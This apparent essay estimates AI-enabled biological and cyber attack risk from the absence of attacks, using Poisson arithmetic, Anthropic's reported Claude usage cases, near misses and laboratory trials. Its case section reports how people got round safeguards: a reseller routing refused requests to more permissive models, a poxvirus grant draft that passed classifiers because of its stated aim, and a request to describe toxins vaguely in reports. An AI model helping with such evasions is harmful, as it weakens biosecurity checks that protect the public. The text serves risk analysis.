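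As of early December 2026, no investigator appears to have credibly linked a completed biological attack to AI. People still face charges over biological agents, but *Ohio man charged for possessing dangerous biological weapon, ricin* (Phillips, 2026), which describes a federal indictment for possessing the toxin, reports no attack and no use of AI.

Adding the small incidents back in would not help much. Bioterrorism incidents have historically occurred about once a year, so the expected number over four years is about four. If AI raised the rate by half, the expected number would be six. But even at the historical rate, six or more incidents would occur in about 21 percent of four-year periods, and investigators would still have to establish whether AI was involved.

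### What four quiet years can show

The absence of AI-enabled biological attacks since 2023 is evidence of something, and simple arithmetic shows how much. Under the same Poisson model as for the incident counts, the chance of seeing no attacks in *T* years at an average rate of λ a year is:

P(0) = e<sup>−λ*T*</sup>

The 95 percent upper limit is the rate at which four years without an attack would have had only a 5 percent chance:

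e<sup>−4λ</sup> = 0.05, so λ = ln(20) / 4 ≈ 0.75

Four quiet years are therefore hard to square with an attack every year, but not with one every two years.

The record is even less use for choosing between lower estimates. If one analyst expects 0.01 attacks a year and another expects 0.1, the quiet years favour the first by:

e<sup>−0.04</sup> / e<sup>−0.4</sup> = e<sup>0.36</sup> ≈ 1.4

The analysts' two rates differ by a factor of ten, yet after four years of evidence, someone who started out thinking them equally likely should give the lower one a probability of only 59 percent.

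| Annual rates compared | Support for the lower rate after four quiet years | Quiet years needed for 20-to-1 support |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 and 1 | 37 to 1 | 3 |
| 0.01 and 0.1 | 1.4 to 1 | 33 |
| 0.003 and 0.015 | 1.05 to 1 | 250 |
| 0.001 and 0.01 | 1.04 to 1 | 333 |

The third row uses the two expert forecasts of a large human-caused epidemic, 0.3 and 1.5 percent a year. Strong evidence for the lower figure would require about 250 years without such an epidemic, which is too long to be useful for interpreting o3's score.

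Analysts would learn much more from a single attack, awful as that would be. One AI-enabled attack in four years would favour a rate of 0.1 a year over 0.01 by about 7 to 1, while equally strong evidence for the lower rate would take about 22 years without an attack.

Even these figures are optimistic, because they are calculated by giving all four years equal weight. The models of 2023 were much weaker than those of 2026, so the earlier years are weak evidence about the danger from current models. If only one year is relevant, the upper limit rises from 0.75 to 3 attacks a year. Investigators may also miss attacks, and if they would recognise only half of them, the four-year limit doubles to 1.5 a year. Anthropic notes that a deliberate release of a virus that already circulates naturally would be hard to distinguish from an ordinary outbreak.

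Safeguards also make a lack of incidents harder to interpret, as they do in cyber. Anthropic restricts biological help from its strongest models, so a year without AI-enabled biological incidents might reflect those restrictions rather than the models' lack of ability.

### Five cases from Anthropic's logs

Without attacks to study, researchers can examine what people ask models to do. Anthropic's September 2026 report, which also contains the cyber cases, describes five uses of Claude that could support the development of biological weapons. Anthropic believes no private company had published such evidence before.

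One case began when a classifier blocked a request for help with a grant application. The application proposed gain-of-function research on a mosquito-borne virus, which is research that gives an organism new or enhanced properties. Anthropic traced the request to a platform that gave dozens of life scientists access to Claude from regions where the company doesn't offer it. The platform's developer later had it use more permissive models for requests that Claude would refuse.

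In another case, a researcher spent weeks using Claude to plan work on how bird flu adapts to mammals. Anthropic's classifiers confined the researcher to two of its weakest models, which gave mainly clerical help. A customer of a different reseller used the much stronger Claude Opus 5 to draft an entire grant application on poxviruses in about an hour. The classifiers did not block it, partly because the stated aim was to weaken a virus.

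The other two cases involved venoms and toxins. Both researchers worked in state-supported programmes and described largely medical goals. One asked Claude to describe certain toxins and viral proteins vaguely in progress reports.

The people in these cases are working scientists, and Anthropic does not claim that they intended harm. All five projects were dual-use, meaning the same results could help someone develop a treatment or a weapon. Anthropic also examined 30 days of activity associated with what it calls adversarial state institutions and found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science.

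Anthropic concedes in the same report that evaluations "cannot concretely demonstrate" that anyone would use a model's abilities to make biological weapons. The cases add only a little evidence that someone would. They show that scientists doing sensitive work want American models enough to get around restrictions. This bears on whether people can get a model and choose to use it, which are steps between a capability score and actual harm.

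Testing whether scores predict harm requires a harmful outcome, and none of the cases has one. It also requires comparing models with different scores, but the researchers did not choose freely between models. The bird flu researcher used weak models because the classifiers blocked the strong ones. Anthropic judged that the weak models had given limited help, which is consistent with their test results. But Anthropic also ran those tests, and its investigators knew which models they were assessing.

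Anthropic takes the cases as evidence of state-linked research groups seeking access to its models, "not of the imminence" of biological threats uplifted by Claude. That reading is reasonable, but outsiders have to trust the company's account of the facts because it withheld the names of the institutions, the countries and many of the scientific details. In *AI has been misused for biological weapons research, surveillance and cyber attacks*, Combs quotes a social media user who complained that the claims cannot be verified. This problem will probably persist, because publishing the missing details might expose innocent scientists to harm or give useful information to dangerous ones.

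The lack of stated intent is also limited reassurance. Anthropic gives the example of Biopreparat, the Soviet biological weapons programme, which employed thousands of researchers, most of whom believed they were doing basic or defensive work. Usage logs from such a programme might look much like the logs in these five cases. In cyber, unauthorised access is itself harmful and the victim can often confirm it, whereas a grant application might lead to a vaccine, a weapon or nothing at all, and investigators can seldom tell which from the logs.

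### How far the cyber check reaches

There is plenty of evidence about ordinary cyber intrusions. But the most serious cyber forecasts concern attacks that kill many people or cripple a country's essential services, and no AI-enabled attack on record has done either. The same calculation used for biology applies here. Four years without a catastrophic AI-enabled cyberattack puts the upper limit on the rate near 0.75 a year, and does little to distinguish a rate of 0.01 from one of 0.1.

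Analysts can use the many smaller attacks to estimate the risk of an extreme one only if they assume how quickly attacks become rarer as damage increases. Suppose 100 AI-enabled attacks a year each cause more than $10 million in damage. If every tenfold increase in damage makes attacks ten times rarer, about 0.1 attacks a year will cause more than $10 billion. If it makes them only five times rarer, the figure is 0.8. Analysts would struggle to tell which pattern holds from a few years of incidents, yet the two estimates differ by a factor of eight.

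The pattern might also stop holding before it reached the extreme. A self-spreading worm does damage differently from a criminal who extorts one company at a time. Whether data extortion had 17 victims or 17,000, we could not use that count to estimate how often someone would release such a worm or how far it would spread.

Smaller cyberattacks provide some evidence about larger ones because they involve many of the same skills. Claude stole credentials in GTG-1002, which showed that it could do that part of a larger attack. Biology offers less of this kind of evidence. Contaminating food or possessing a toxin requires very different skills from creating a pathogen that could cause a pandemic, so even a series of small biological crimes would be a poor guide to catastrophic ones.

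The best trial in biology, by Hong and colleagues, had a control group, so they could see how novices did without AI. This is an advantage over cyber, where there are many AI-enabled intrusions but no comparison group. However, biology has no such real-world events to check its risk estimates against.

### Could near misses or laboratory trials fill the gap?

Airlines and nuclear operators learn from accidents that nearly happened, and people who estimate biological risk could try the same. *I served as the White House's top biosecurity official* (Panjabi, 2026) argues that governments and companies need clear triggers for action before a crisis. One such trigger could be a near miss, in which someone tried to make a biological weapon with AI's help but failed or got caught.

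Near misses are useful because they should be more common than attacks. Suppose that one in 50 attempts leads to an attack. A rate of 0.01 attacks a year would then mean one attempt every two years, and a rate of 0.1 would mean five attempts a year. Over four years, the expected number of attempts would be two at the lower rate and 20 at the higher rate. If investigators could find nearly all the attempts, they could easily distinguish between the two rates.

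The weakest part of this estimate is the assumption that one attempt in 50 leads to an attack. If one in five did, two attempts in four years would imply 0.1 attacks a year instead of 0.01. Counting near misses therefore moves much of the uncertainty from the number of attacks to the share of attempts that succeed. This still helps, because researchers can study some of what determines that share without waiting for a disaster.

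Anthropic's five cases would not count as near misses, since nobody has shown that anyone was trying to make a weapon. The Ohio ricin case might help if the charges proved true and investigators published what the man had tried to do and whether he had used AI. A useful record would include which model a person used, what help it gave and where the attempt failed. Police and intelligence agencies may already know of such cases, but Bengio and colleagues point out that much of the relevant information is classified.

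Laboratory trials could provide evidence of how often attempts succeed, at least for some steps. They would be most valuable if researchers repeated them. For example, repeating the Active Site trial every year with the same tasks and newer models would let researchers compare the models' test scores with what people achieved in the laboratory each year. That would show whether better scores predict better laboratory work, but not whether anyone would use the skills to cause harm.

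Participants in the forecasting survey were asked to imagine a repeat of the trial in which 25 percent of people with AI completed the core tasks, compared with 5 percent of those without. Given that result, their median estimate of the probability of a large outbreak rose from 0.3 to 0.7 percent. But they expected only 7 percent of the AI group to succeed in 2026 and 11 percent in 2030, and a trial with 77 people in each group would probably miss a change that small.

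Testing people with more training would make the trials more informative. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* suggests that users with some university-level biology may benefit more than novices, because they can ask more precise questions and judge the answers. They are also more likely to finish the tasks. If 30 percent of biology graduates succeeded without AI, a trial with about 50 people per group would have a good chance of detecting whether AI doubled that rate.
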